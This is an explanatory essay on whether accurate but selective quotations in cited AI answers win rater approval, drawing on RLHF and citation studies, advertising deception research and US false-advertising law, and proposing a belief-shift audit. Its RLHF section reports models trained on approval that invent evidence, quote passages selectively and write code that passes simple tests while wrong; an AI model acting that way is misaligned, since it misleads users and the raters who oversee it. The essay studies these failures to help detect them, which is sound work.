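A rater who takes selected facts at face value forms a mistaken belief, as any reader would, and can also affect answers that many other people will read, because developers train AI models on raters' judgments.

Experiments suggest that people notice some faults in citations and miss others, and that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing. But these experiments didn't test accurate but selective quotations on their own, so the claim that selective answers win more approval than balanced ones is still an assumption. If they do, simple arithmetic shows how they could become more common.

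### Evidence that convinces the rater

GopherCite, an early system from DeepMind, was built to answer each question with a short claim and a quotation from a web page (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Software forced the quotation to match the page word for word, and human raters judged whether it supported the claim.

Each rater saw a question and two answers, marked whether each answer was plausible and supported, and then chose the better one. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable reply in a conversation, and supported if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced.

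This is close to asking for a belief shift, since raters report whether the evidence has persuaded them. They aren't asked whether other evidence points the other way. A rater who suspected an omission could say they needed more information, but Enke's experiments suggest that people often don't think about missing information.

Other parts of the task made omissions harder to catch. Raters weren't allowed to use a search engine, and they saw the title of the quoted page but not its web address. If both answers were plausible and supported, raters could prefer the one with shorter evidence. Shorter quotations save time but can leave out context that a reader needs. But the researchers warned raters that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might be deliberate lies.

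Menick and colleagues then trained a reward model on 33,242 rated pairs of answers. The model predicts which answers raters will prefer, so it can stand in for them during training. Like the raters, it received only the quotation and not the rest of the page, so it couldn't detect missing context by comparing the two.

To join the main pool, raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 85% of test comparisons. This screened out careless raters. But if the researchers judged those comparisons from the same quotations, they could have missed what the quotations left out, and raters who missed it too would have passed.

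Raters found 80% of GopherCite's best answers to short factual questions both plausible and supported, and 67% of its best answers to questions that asked for an explanation. An answer can get this rating and still be incomplete, as one of the randomly chosen examples shows. Asked where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from, GopherCite answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska". It quoted a page, apparently written by a seller, that referred to "our sockeye salmon". Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, and the quotation does match it. But the page describes one company's fish, and fishing crews also catch wild sockeye in Canada and Russia.

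### What a genuine quotation doesn't guarantee

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead people and models to repeat misconceptions. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. In a separate evaluation, raters saw the same answers without the quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers. They judged only 22.2% to be truthful and informative.

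The two evaluations used different criteria, so the gap doesn't mean that the quotations fooled raters in more than a third of cases. Some of the answers were also obviously false if taken literally. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters' comments suggest they knew such answers weren't true and marked them as supported anyway.

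Requiring systems to quote their evidence contributed to the problem. If no web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, a system has nothing to quote for the true answer. Negative claims are hard to support for the same reason. Supporting the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher would require quoting every president's occupations.

Menick and colleagues list cherry-picked quotations as a separate limitation. A quoted study can look convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. GopherCite could use only one quotation per answer, so it had little room to present conflicting evidence even when it had found some. The researchers suggest having a second AI search for quotations against the answer, so that raters would see evidence from both sides. They didn't measure how often GopherCite's quotations were misleading in this way.

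### Do people notice what a citation supports?

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied which answers ordinary users prefer when nobody tells them how to judge. Unlike GopherCite's raters, who had to look at the evidence, these users could ignore it. On a public website, people put their own questions to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better response. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes over seven weeks.

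They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates how a difference between two responses relates to the chance that a user prefers one of them. For a single feature, with everything else equal, the formula is:

probability of preferring A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × d))

Here d is the normalised difference between responses A and B on that feature, and β is the coefficient the researchers estimate. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference and the probability is 50%.

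Users preferred responses with more citations (β = 0.209). To find out whether it mattered if the citations supported the claims, Miroyan and colleagues had an AI model split the responses from about 800 conversations into individual claims. The model then compared each claim with the page cited for it and labelled the citation as supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, which with d = 1 correspond to a 57.2% and a 56.7% chance of being preferred. Contradicting citations had no significant association with preference, but if they were rare, the analysis had little chance of detecting a penalty.

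These figures don't prove that adding an irrelevant citation wins votes. Longer responses usually contain more claims and more citations of every kind, and length had an even larger coefficient, 0.334. For some of the citations labelled irrelevant, the response had inferred only slightly more than the page supported. The votes are also partly a matter of taste. When three experts judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random voting would give 50%.

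Even with perfect labels, this analysis wouldn't detect an answer that selectively leaves out important context. If an answer quotes the US attorney on the discarded Trump ballots but omits that a worker discarded them by mistake, the citation still counts as supporting the answer.

The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis, such as weighing the pros and cons of nuclear energy. Unfortunately, answers to such requests can easily mislead by citing only one side.

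### Why researchers preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* that people prefer fewer citations, which seems to contradict Search Arena. They analysed two collections of judgments about AI answers to scientific questions. SciArena contains 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA contains 169 by people who had or were studying for PhDs.

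In SciArena, a one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in citation count was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of an answer being preferred, while the same increase in citation diversity was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. ResearchQA showed the same pattern, with a 6.5-point fall for count and an 11.7-point rise for diversity.

The way the researchers measured diversity explains part of the conflict. They used the Shannon index:

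diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites six sources once each has a diversity of log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58, and so does an answer that cites each of them twice, even though it has 12 citations. So when the analysis holds diversity constant, a higher citation count largely means citing the same sources again. In Search Arena's basic result, a higher count can also mean citing more sources. People may like seeing many sources but dislike seeing the same one repeatedly.

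Hou and colleagues also controlled for each answer's length and amount of unique content, so citation count is less likely to stand in for a longer or more informative answer. Their judges were researchers with access to the cited papers, whereas Search Arena drew on the general public and covered topics from shopping to current events. Both studies are correlational, so they can't show how much each of these differences matters.

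In ResearchQA, judges also penalised mismatched citations, by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A citation is mismatched if its number appears in the text but not in the reference list, or the reverse. Judges can spot this without opening a source, so the result doesn't show that they notice when a source fails to support a claim.

People penalised a visible clerical error in one study, while irrelevant citations were associated with more votes in another. A selective quotation can be free of clerical errors and relevant to the question. Diverse sources don't rule out selectivity either, because an answer that cites only the three favourable studies out of ten has a diversity of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58, the same as an answer that cites any other three.

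Developers often use AI models as judges in place of human raters, and Hou and colleagues tested four such judges on the ResearchQA answers. When they put wrong years in the reference list or shuffled the words in the titles, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped web addresses between references, so that links led to the wrong papers, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges could not open the links. They could react to how a reference looked, but not to what the source said or what other sources would have added.

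People want citations where mistakes could have serious consequences. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two sentences from Wikipedia should have a citation. Participants chose medical sentences over those from every other category, in 57% to 76% of comparisons. But wanting citations doesn't mean people check them, and a medical answer can cite many sources while still being selective about the evidence.

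### Detailed answers and unreliable assistants

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured people's beliefs directly, rather than which answers they preferred. In their preregistered experiment, 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response to each.

The researchers varied how detailed the responses were and whether their tone was hedged, neutral or assertive. A low-detail response had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, while a high-detail response had at least two of each.

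In Wu and colleagues' study, more detailed answers shifted beliefs about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position (95% confidence interval roughly 1.4 to 6.0). This doesn't contradict *Just the Facts*, because its test of shorter answers could have missed an effect of this size. Wu and colleagues changed citations, facts and statistics together, so their result doesn't show the effect of citations alone.

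Compared with a hedged tone, a neutral tone shifted beliefs 5.8 points further and an assertive tone 3.4 points further. This could put balanced answers at a disadvantage, because an honest summary of conflicting studies usually needs some hedging, while an answer that mentions only the favourable studies can state its conclusion plainly.

The experiment doesn't show that detail misleads people, though, because the AI was always right on the factual claims and the opinions had no correct answer. Participants' accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read the AI's responses.

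In 9.8% of cases, participants also misread which side the AI had taken, even though the responses were short. Developers therefore can't assume that readers will draw the conclusion an answer seems to support.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested in four experiments whether people learn to distrust an AI that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was usually an AI that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

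In the first experiment, 123 students talked with GPT-4.5, a model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Depending on the condition, the AI was right in all, half or none of the first four discussions, and students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth discussion, the AI always disagreed with them on a question they had been unsure about. Its answer was adopted by 95% of students if it had always been right before, and by 61% if it had always been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

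Feedback helped people adjust their trust, but only partly. Without feedback, a good track record didn't reliably make the AI more persuasive. A consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one.

Participants in the first experiment were also no harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones. They could tell that the unhelpful assistant was often wrong, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely explanations.

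Raters often lack useful feedback. Menick and colleagues taught their raters how to apply the criteria by showing them the correct evaluations of a few practice examples. But a rater who approves a selective answer may never hear about the evidence it left out. Jones and colleagues studied persuasive chats without citations, so their percentages don't apply to raters. Raters can also be more critical of an answer than someone who has asked for advice.

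### Training a model on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model learns from human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and adjust the main model so its answers score higher.

The main model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is very small and old by current standards. It read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare AI responses.

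Thirty-five evaluators then judged which answer was correct. They could see the passage, had three minutes per question, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one.

| Reward model | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Judgments of similar arguments | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
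| General preferences | Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| General preferences | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Evaluators approved of the trained models' answers 6.0 and 9.4 points more often than before, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. The evaluators used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they weren't simply less careful. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

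The researchers also read the arguments to see what had changed. The model invented evidence before and after training, but did so more convincingly afterward. It also quoted selected parts of the passage to support wrong answers, which caused trouble even for evaluators who looked up the quotations. Its arguments became more consistent and their logical errors harder to spot. These techniques appeared together, so the experiment can't show how much selective quotation contributed.

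A second task, writing computer programs, shows how a model can learn to pass a check without doing the job. Evaluators usually tested programs with a few simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After this training, some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. A quote check is also a simple test, so if it is the only check on the evidence, a model can learn to pass it without giving readers a more accurate picture.

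### An example of ten rounds of approval

An invented example shows how selective answers could spread through training. An AI system produces 100 answers, and a quote check rejects 20 because their quotations are made up or don't support the text. Of the 80 that pass, 70 are balanced and right, and 10 are selective and wrong. Raters approve 60% of the balanced answers and 75% of the selective ones.

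The developers then adjust the system so that each kind of answer appears in proportion to the approvals it received. If s is the share of selective answers, the share in the next round is:

new s = 0.75s ÷ (0.75s + 0.60(1 − s))

It is easier to follow the ratio of selective to balanced answers. The ratio starts at 10 to 70, and each round multiplies it by 0.75 ÷ 0.60 = 1.25. After ten rounds it is:

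(10 ÷ 70) × 1.25¹⁰ ≈ 1.33

A ratio of 1.33 to 1 means that about 57% of the answers are selective.

| Round | Selective and wrong | Balanced and right | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12.5% | 87.5% | 61.9% |
| 1 | 15.2% | 84.8% | 62.3% |
| 5 | 30.4% | 69.6% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 68.6% |

Developers who tracked only approval and the quote check would think the system was improving, because approval would have risen by almost 7 points and every quotation would still be genuine. They would miss that the share of right answers had halved.

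The result depends most on the assumption that raters approve selective answers more often. If they approved both kinds equally often, the share of selective answers would stay at 12.5%. If they approved 62% of selective answers instead of 75%, the share would reach only about 17% after ten rounds, and if they approved 50%, it would fall to about 2%.

The example also assumes that approval rates never change, that every selective answer is wrong, and that the system can produce selective answers as easily as balanced ones. In practice, developers usually train on comparisons between answers. They often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, as Menick and colleagues did, which would slow the spread of selective answers. The choice of ten rounds is also arbitrary, and six would give about 35%.

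Selection can also work much faster than this. GopherCite could generate many candidate answers and return the one that its reward model scored highest. With 64 candidates, this raised the share of factual answers that raters found plausible and supported from 50.4% to 80.0%, without any further training. Now suppose that a reward model always scores selective answers slightly higher, and that a system picks the best of 16 independent candidates from the original mix. It will return a selective answer whenever at least one candidate is selective:

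1 − 0.875¹⁶ ≈ 0.88

That is an extreme case, but it would turn a 12.5% share of selective answers into 88% in a single step.

### Would selective answers win more approval?

In Brenner and colleagues' court cases, people who had seen one side were slightly more confident than people who had seen both. Raters asked whether the evidence convinces them might also be more confident when they see only one side. A selective answer can also use shorter evidence and less hedging.

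Other findings suggest instead that raters may favor balanced answers, which are often longer and may cite a wider range of sources. People preferred longer answers in Search Arena and more diverse citations in SciArena. Costello and colleagues' ratings of misleading AI are inconclusive on this question because the results of their separate studies and pooled analysis conflict.

The result probably depends on the question the AI is asked. In the earlier example of ten studies, three favourable quotations leave a trusting reader 77% confident in the claim. If the other seven studies went against the claim, a balanced answer describing all ten could leave the reader 84% confident that it is false. The balanced answer would then be more convincing than the selective one.

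But if five studies were favourable and five unfavourable, the full record would leave the reader at 50%, and a balanced answer would have to present the evidence as evenly split. A selective answer could quote only the five favourable studies and leave a trusting reader 88% confident. Selective answers are therefore most likely to win approval where the evidence is mixed, unless raters give credit for expressing uncertainty.

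### From headlines to raters

In the Facebook study, fact-checkers flagged false posts but not accurate stories that misled, because those stories contained nothing false. The quote check in the reweighting example likewise removes invented quotations but leaves genuine ones that mislead. If the 20 rejected answers in that example were all wrong, the check cut the share of wrong answers from 30% to 12.5%, but all the wrong answers that remained were selective.

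The numbers from Facebook don't apply to AI answers, because they depend on how many people saw each story. For an AI system, the equivalent of views is how often it gives selective answers and how many people read them, and the Facebook study has no data on either.

Raters also differ from people scrolling through a news feed because checking is their job, and some can look at the sources or search for others. This should help, but how much depends on their instructions and time. Menick and colleagues told their raters not to search. Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators the whole passage and paid them for accuracy, but the trained models still misled them.

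Seeing two answers side by side may protect raters better. If one answer omits a fact and the other includes it, the rater can see the missing evidence. But both answers may omit the same fact, especially if they draw on the same search results. The protection would also weaken as selective answers spread. In the example, if the two answers are drawn independently, a selective answer would be paired with a balanced one 87.5% of the time at the start, but only 43% after ten rounds.

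Raters also don't always prefer the answer that misled them, because they can believe a selective answer and still choose one that is better organised. One of Menick and colleagues' raters said it was sometimes hard to choose between answers that gave similar information in different words, and other raters often chose based on structure instead of content. To find out whether human ratings favour selective quotations, researchers would have to measure both what raters believe and which answer they choose.

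## How did advertising research and law learn to measure misleading truths?

Advertising researchers and courts dealt with true-but-misleading claims decades before AI systems began citing sources. The researchers measured what people believed after seeing an advertisement and compared it with what others believed after seeing a corrected version. US courts accept similar survey evidence, but judges sometimes disregard a survey if they think no reasonable person could have misunderstood the claim.

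### From what advertisers claim to what readers believe

In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) distinguished three ways to judge an advertisement. Fraud depends on the advertiser, who must have intended to create a false belief. Falsity depends on the message, which must differ from the facts. Misleadingness depends on the audience, whose beliefs after seeing the ad must differ from the facts.

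The researchers rejected fraud as a test because an ad can harm buyers whatever the advertiser intended, and intent is hard to prove. They rejected falsity because a false claim does no harm if nobody believes it, while a true claim can do great harm by creating a false belief. In one of their examples, a television commercial used close-ups to make toy racing cars look faster than they were. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, found it deceptive.

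Anyone who tests beliefs instead of claims has to decide which mistaken beliefs to count. Dole advertised bananas as having about 85 calories, which is true only of small ones. A medium-sized banana has 101. Dole has no reason to correct people who believe the figure is 85, since they may buy more bananas because of it, but it would gain by correcting people who believe the figure is 130.

Russo and colleagues therefore called estimates below 100 "misleadingly false" and estimates above 101 "correctably false", and counted only the misleadingly false ones. A rule based only on distance from the truth would treat both kinds of error alike.

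### Ten advertisements in three conditions

The researchers chose ten advertisements from popular magazines of 1975 to 1978, each with a misleading claim that they could check and remove. They made a corrected version of each ad, changing only the misleading part. Some corrections were visibly typed in, so the researchers altered the look of the originals in the same way.

The researchers recruited 99 members of parents', church and women's organisations in the Chicago area, and dropped 17 who had trouble reading four or more of the ads. The remaining 82 were in four groups. Each group saw seven or eight of the ten ads, some original and some corrected, and answered questions about the others without seeing them. Nobody saw two versions of the same ad.

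Participants looked at each ad for 30 to 90 seconds and earned ten cents for their organisation for correctly answering a factual question about it. They probably read more carefully than people leafing through a magazine. After the last ad, they answered questions about the misleading claims and about one legitimate claim per ad.

An ad is incrementally misleading if significantly more people hold the false belief after seeing it than without seeing it. For the banana ad, 92% of those who saw it held the false belief, compared with 44% of those who hadn't, a difference of 48 percentage points. Half of those who saw the ad (13 of 26) answered exactly 85 calories, compared with 1 of 36 who hadn't, so the ad was almost certainly the cause.

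The other incrementally misleading ad showed a Chevrolet Nova above a price of $3,823, which didn't include the striped tyres, wheel covers and side mouldings in the picture. The car shown cost $3,948, but readers had to work that out by adding three prices from the text. The ad misled 65% of the people who saw it, and nobody in the group without the ad made the same error.

An ad that described Nature Valley granola bars as "wholesome" shows why the comparison group matters. People who saw it thought, on average, that a bar provided 32% of the recommended daily amount of eight important nutrients, when the real figure was 2%. The researchers counted 82% of them as misled. But so were 87% of the people who hadn't seen the ad, probably because granola cereal already had a healthy image.

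### Ads that exploit an existing belief

An ad can benefit from a false belief that it didn't create. To detect this, Russo and colleagues compared each original ad with its corrected version, and called the original exploitively misleading if significantly fewer people held the false belief after seeing the corrected version. The ads for Dole and the Nova also met this criterion, as did four ads that hadn't significantly increased false beliefs.

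| Product | Misled without an ad | Misled after the original | Misled after the correction | Researchers' finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dole bananas | 44% | 92% | 20% | Incrementally misleading |
| Chevrolet Nova | 0% | 65% | 16% | Incrementally misleading |
| Carlton cigarettes | 94% | 92% | 40% | Exploitively misleading |
| Diet Imperial margarine | 85% | 100% | 24% | Exploitively misleading |
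| Granola bars | 87% | 82% | 56% | Exploitively misleading |
| Tang breakfast drink | 39% | 40% | 12% | Exploitively misleading |
| Kellogg's cereal | 60% | 88% | 92% | Neither shown |
| Mudd acne treatment | 61% | 82% | 74% | Neither shown |
| Cheerios | 60% | 68% | 69% | Neither shown |
| Fleischmann's margarine | 88% | 94% | 95% | Neither shown |

The Carlton ad misled through selective facts. It truthfully described Carlton as the cigarette lowest in tar and listed the tar content of six rival brands. The lowest of these had 5 milligrams, but the list left out three brands with less, including one with 1 milligram. After seeing the original list, 92% of people thought the second-lowest brand had more than 1 milligram, compared with 40% after seeing a list of the six lowest rivals.

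The ad for Diet Imperial margarine misled by omitting that the product was half water and therefore unsuitable for baking. Everyone who saw the original ad held the misleading belief. When the researchers added "Do not use in baking", the share fell to 24%. In both cases, a comparison with people who had seen no ad would have missed the problem, because most of them already held the false belief. The same could happen in a test of AI answers about a common misconception.

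The groups were small, with 15 to 46 people in each comparison. Two groups of 20 usually have to differ by about 30 points for the difference to be statistically significant. The 52-point fall for Carlton has a margin of error of about 24 points, so the effect is clearly real but its size is uncertain.

The results for granola bars and Tang are weaker than the table suggests. Russo and colleagues reported both as significant at the 5% level, but a standard two-sided test on their figures gives p-values of about 0.10 and just over 0.05. So the evidence is strong for only two of the four ads classed as exploitively misleading, Carlton and Diet Imperial. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed real effects. The Kellogg's ad, for example, increased the share of misled people by 28 points, which narrowly missed significance.

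### What a correction can prove

Even a large fall in a false belief after a correction doesn't show that the original ad exploited that belief. The new Carlton list taught people a fact that hardly anyone knew, and it might have done so just as well in a leaflet. To show exploitation more directly, Russo and colleagues suggested measuring how confident people are in the false belief, or how much it affects their opinion of the product. They mention an earlier experiment in which a Listerine mouthwash ad made a false belief more important to people without making it more common.

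They also expected advertisers to object that the test would force them to educate the public. They replied that regulators often have good reason to require information, such as a warning on a drug. They thought the question of whether the harm justifies such a requirement was separate from whether the ad misleads. But someone still has to decide which missing facts count, since almost any ad would fail the test if researchers could add every fact that buyers don't know.

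Removing a claim avoids this difficulty because it gives people no new information. The researchers corrected the granola ad by deleting "wholesome", and they recommend this as the most cautious test. The test is also harder to pass, which may be why the granola result was so weak.

A correction should also leave the ad's legitimate message intact. On average, 73% of people who saw either version of an ad answered correctly about its legitimate claim, compared with 44% of those who saw no ad. Nearly everyone who saw a Carlton ad learned that Carlton was lowest in tar, whether the list of rivals was selective or complete, so the company apparently didn't need the misleading list to make that point.

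True and false beliefs aren't always easy to separate. Russo and colleagues imagine a painkiller, Efficax, that relieves every common pain except one. The more an ad convinces people that Efficax is powerful, the more of them may assume it relieves that pain too, even if the ad clearly states the exception. A correction strong enough to prevent the mistake might also make people doubt the true claim. The researchers don't apply their corrected-ad test to such cases, and leave regulators to weigh the benefit against the harm.

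Asking about a belief can also change it. If people see a lottery ad and a researcher then asks about their chances of winning, most will correctly answer that the chances are small. But they might not have thought about the odds if they hadn't been asked, so asking hides the ad's effect.

A researcher's question can also create an error. In *Consumer Involvement and Deception*, Johar studied ads with incomplete comparisons, such as a claim that a product is "better" without saying than what. People who paid close attention tended to fill in the gap wrongly while reading. Less attentive people sometimes filled it in only when the researcher asked, which made it look as if the ad had deceived them. Close attention protected people in a second experiment, where ads with an inconspicuous qualification deceived only the less attentive.

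### Comparing implied claims with true and false ones

Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues (1988), in *Deception by implication*, tested computer-made ads for fictional brands of ibuprofen painkiller. They compared claims that might mislead by implication with two controls, one giving no information about the feature and one giving true information about it. These controls resemble the missing ad and corrected ad that Russo and colleagues used, but the invented brands had no reputation that could influence the answers.

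Claims that expanded on a literal truth increased false beliefs about the brands. They also increased people's liking for the brands and willingness to buy them. Adding a qualification to such claims reduced these effects but didn't eliminate them.

A more recent experiment added an outright falsehood to the comparison. Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception*, showed 396 American adults with obesity a web page for Calavert, a fictional weight-loss drug that worked only alongside a reduced-calorie diet. Each participant saw one of three headlines, chosen at random. The accurate one mentioned the diet, one left it out, and one falsely claimed that the drug worked with any diet. A footnote on every page explained that taking Calavert alone wasn't enough.

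Participants rated several statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The true statement that the drug required a diet averaged 5.47 after the accurate headline, 5.12 after the omission and 5.09 after the falsehood. The omission and the falsehood therefore weakened this true belief about equally, though not by much. But only the falsehood made people more likely to believe that the drug worked with any diet. That statement averaged 2.60 after the accurate headline, 2.69 after the omission and 3.61 after the falsehood.

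As with the ballots headline, the conclusion depends on which belief researchers measure. An omission can leave people less sure of the truth without convincing them of the specific falsehood a liar would have stated.

### True but unlawful claims

The FTC can call an ad deceptive without finding a false statement in it. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets three conditions: a representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances, and the matter must be important enough to affect what they choose or do. If an ad targets a particular group, such as terminally ill people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. The FTC judges the ad as a whole, and warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline because reasonable people may read only the headline.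 Not every omission is deceptive, and advertisers aren't liable for every odd interpretation. For example, a bakery can sell Danish pastry under that name even if a few people think it all comes from Denmark. The FTC can often work out an implied claim from the ad itself, but sometimes requires outside evidence of how consumers understand the ad.

Companies can also sue each other under the Lanham Act, a federal law that prohibits false or misleading descriptions of goods in advertising. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, explains the rules in *Pernod Ricard USA, LLC v. Bacardi U.S.A., Inc.* (2011). If a claim is unambiguous and literally false, the court presumes that it deceives people. If the claim is literally true or ambiguous, the company that sues must prove that it deceives, or tends to deceive, a substantial part of its audience.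 According to the law firm Proskauer, proving this almost always requires a consumer survey. The deception must also be likely to influence purchases and harm the company that sues.

### Why a survey needs a control group

A survey can overstate deception because people guess, misremember, or already hold false beliefs. The *Calavert* experiment gives an idea of how much this can matter. When Paquin and colleagues asked which statements had appeared on the page, 35.3% of people who saw the headline with the omission said they had seen the claim that the drug worked with any diet. But 29.5% of those who saw the accurate headline said the same, although the claim wasn't there either. The difference is what the omission might have caused:

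35.3% − 29.5% = 5.8 percentage points

Even that difference could be due to chance. A survey without a control group would have suggested that the page misled more than a third of its readers.

Giri and Herscovici (2023), in *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases*, describe how to test whether a disputed claim affects purchases. Researchers randomly assign people to see the ad with or without the claim, then ask how likely they are to buy the product. This is essentially how Russo and colleagues compared an ad with a corrected version. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* likewise tells federal judges to check whether a survey about cause and effect had a suitable control group or question.

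Legal surveys ask different questions than Russo and colleagues' experiment did. According to the National Law Review, surveys in advertising disputes should ask people what they think an ad says about a product, not what they themselves believe about it. Advertisers are responsible for how reasonable people interpret their ads, and the survey must control for bias from existing beliefs. But someone can understand a claim without believing it, so a legal survey doesn't necessarily show whether an ad changed anyone's mind.

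### When judges disregard a survey

In the *Pernod* case, Bacardi was selling a rum called Havana Club that it made in Puerto Rico. It used the recipe of the family that had produced Havana Club in Cuba before the government took over their business in 1960. Pernod Ricard, whose parent company had a stake in the Cuban-made version, argued that the name misled buyers about where the rum came from. In Pernod's survey, about 18% of people who looked at the bottle thought the rum came from Cuba or contained Cuban ingredients. Bacardi offered no evidence to rebut the survey.

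Pernod still lost. The words "Puerto Rican Rum" were prominent on the front of the bottle, and the back label also stated where the rum was made. The Third Circuit accepted that the name might be misleading on its own, but ruled that no reasonable consumer could be misled by the label as a whole, so the survey made no difference. JLCom Publishing's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) notes that only one earlier case had supported disregarding a survey in this way.

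The judges relied on a case about infant formula advertised as the "1st Choice of Doctors". More doctors recommended it than any other brand, but a survey found that some people took the phrase to mean that most doctors recommended it. That court rejected the survey, reasoning that banning true statements because some people misunderstand them would deprive others of useful information. In a case about Swiss Army knives made in China, roughly 40% of the relevant public wrongly believed that such knives came from Switzerland, and the claim failed too.

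The judges in these cases decided that the law doesn't protect people from certain mistakes, however many make them, so the rulings don't show that the surveys were wrong about what people believed. But a judge who finds a label clear may underestimate how easily others misread it. The Third Circuit warned against this, said such cases should be rare, and advised judges that it will usually be wisest to consider the survey.

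### A survey that succeeded

In 2016, the federal appeals court in New York found a smaller share of misled consumers sufficient in *Church & Dwight Co., Inc. v. SPD Swiss Precision Diagnostics, GMBH*. SPD sold a Clearblue pregnancy test that estimated how many weeks had passed since ovulation. Doctors date a pregnancy from the woman's last menstrual period, which gives a figure about two weeks higher. Church & Dwight, which made a competing test, argued that SPD's packaging implied that the two figures were the same.

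The courts found the original packaging literally false because it unambiguously implied that the test counted weeks as doctors do. SPD's revised box called the product the "Only Test That Estimates Weeks Since Ovulation", which was true. But in Church & Dwight's survey, 16.0% or 17.3% of participants, depending on the calculation, thought that the test estimated weeks of pregnancy and that a doctor would give the same number. The trial court accepted this as sufficient evidence of confusion, and the appeals court agreed.

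SPD objected that the survey couldn't distinguish confusion caused by the box from existing ignorance. The appeals court agreed but said it made no difference, because SPD knew that many women didn't know how doctors count, and its box did too little to tell them. This is close to Russo and colleagues' idea of exploitive misleadingness, although the court relied partly on what SPD knew, which is not part of their test.

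Giri and Herscovici discuss a dispute over the sweetener Splenda in which intent also mattered. Its maker advertised it as "Made from Sugar", which was true, but the finished product contained no sugar. The court admitted a survey of what consumers took the phrase to mean, partly because the company might have meant to mislead them.

Courts don't simply apply a minimum percentage, since about 17% was enough in the Clearblue case but 18% was not enough in the Havana Club case. The biggest difference was how easy the missing fact was to find. Bacardi put the rum's origin in large letters on the front of the bottle, whereas SPD's explanation of how doctors count appeared only in small print on the side of the box.

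Russo and colleagues had already argued against a fixed percentage, because the share of misled people that should cause concern depends on how serious the harm is. For example, misleading a few doctors about a drug could be worse than misleading many shoppers about a snack.

The trial court in the Clearblue case ordered SPD to withdraw the misleading packaging and publish corrective notices. It also required the product to come with a 41-word statement explaining how its estimate differed from a doctor's, and specified the statement's position and type size.

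## How could a belief-shift experiment audit cited AI answers?

Researchers could audit cited answers by showing one group the original answer, a second group a completed answer and a third group no answer, then comparing each group's beliefs with what the evidence supports. This proposal combines existing designs, and the three groups come from Russo and colleagues' advertising study. Google DeepMind and several university teams have already measured how AI changes people's beliefs, but none of the experiments described below included both an expert reference belief and a completed answer.

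### From a question to three groups of readers

The audit would have six steps:

1. Draw a sample of questions that people actually ask the AI system.
2. Have experts set a reference belief for each question before they see any answers.
3. Collect the system's answers and put them through a quote check.
4. Write a completed version of each answer that passes.
5. Randomly assign readers to see no answer, the original answer or the completed answer.
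6. Ask every reader how likely the conclusion is, from 0 to 100.

Suppose a user asks an AI system whether a herbal supplement relieves anxiety. Ten trials have tested the supplement, and three found a benefit. The system quotes those three accurately and doesn't mention the other seven.

The sample should include many questions with mixed evidence, because selective answers are most likely to win approval on those questions. Researchers can then weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question.

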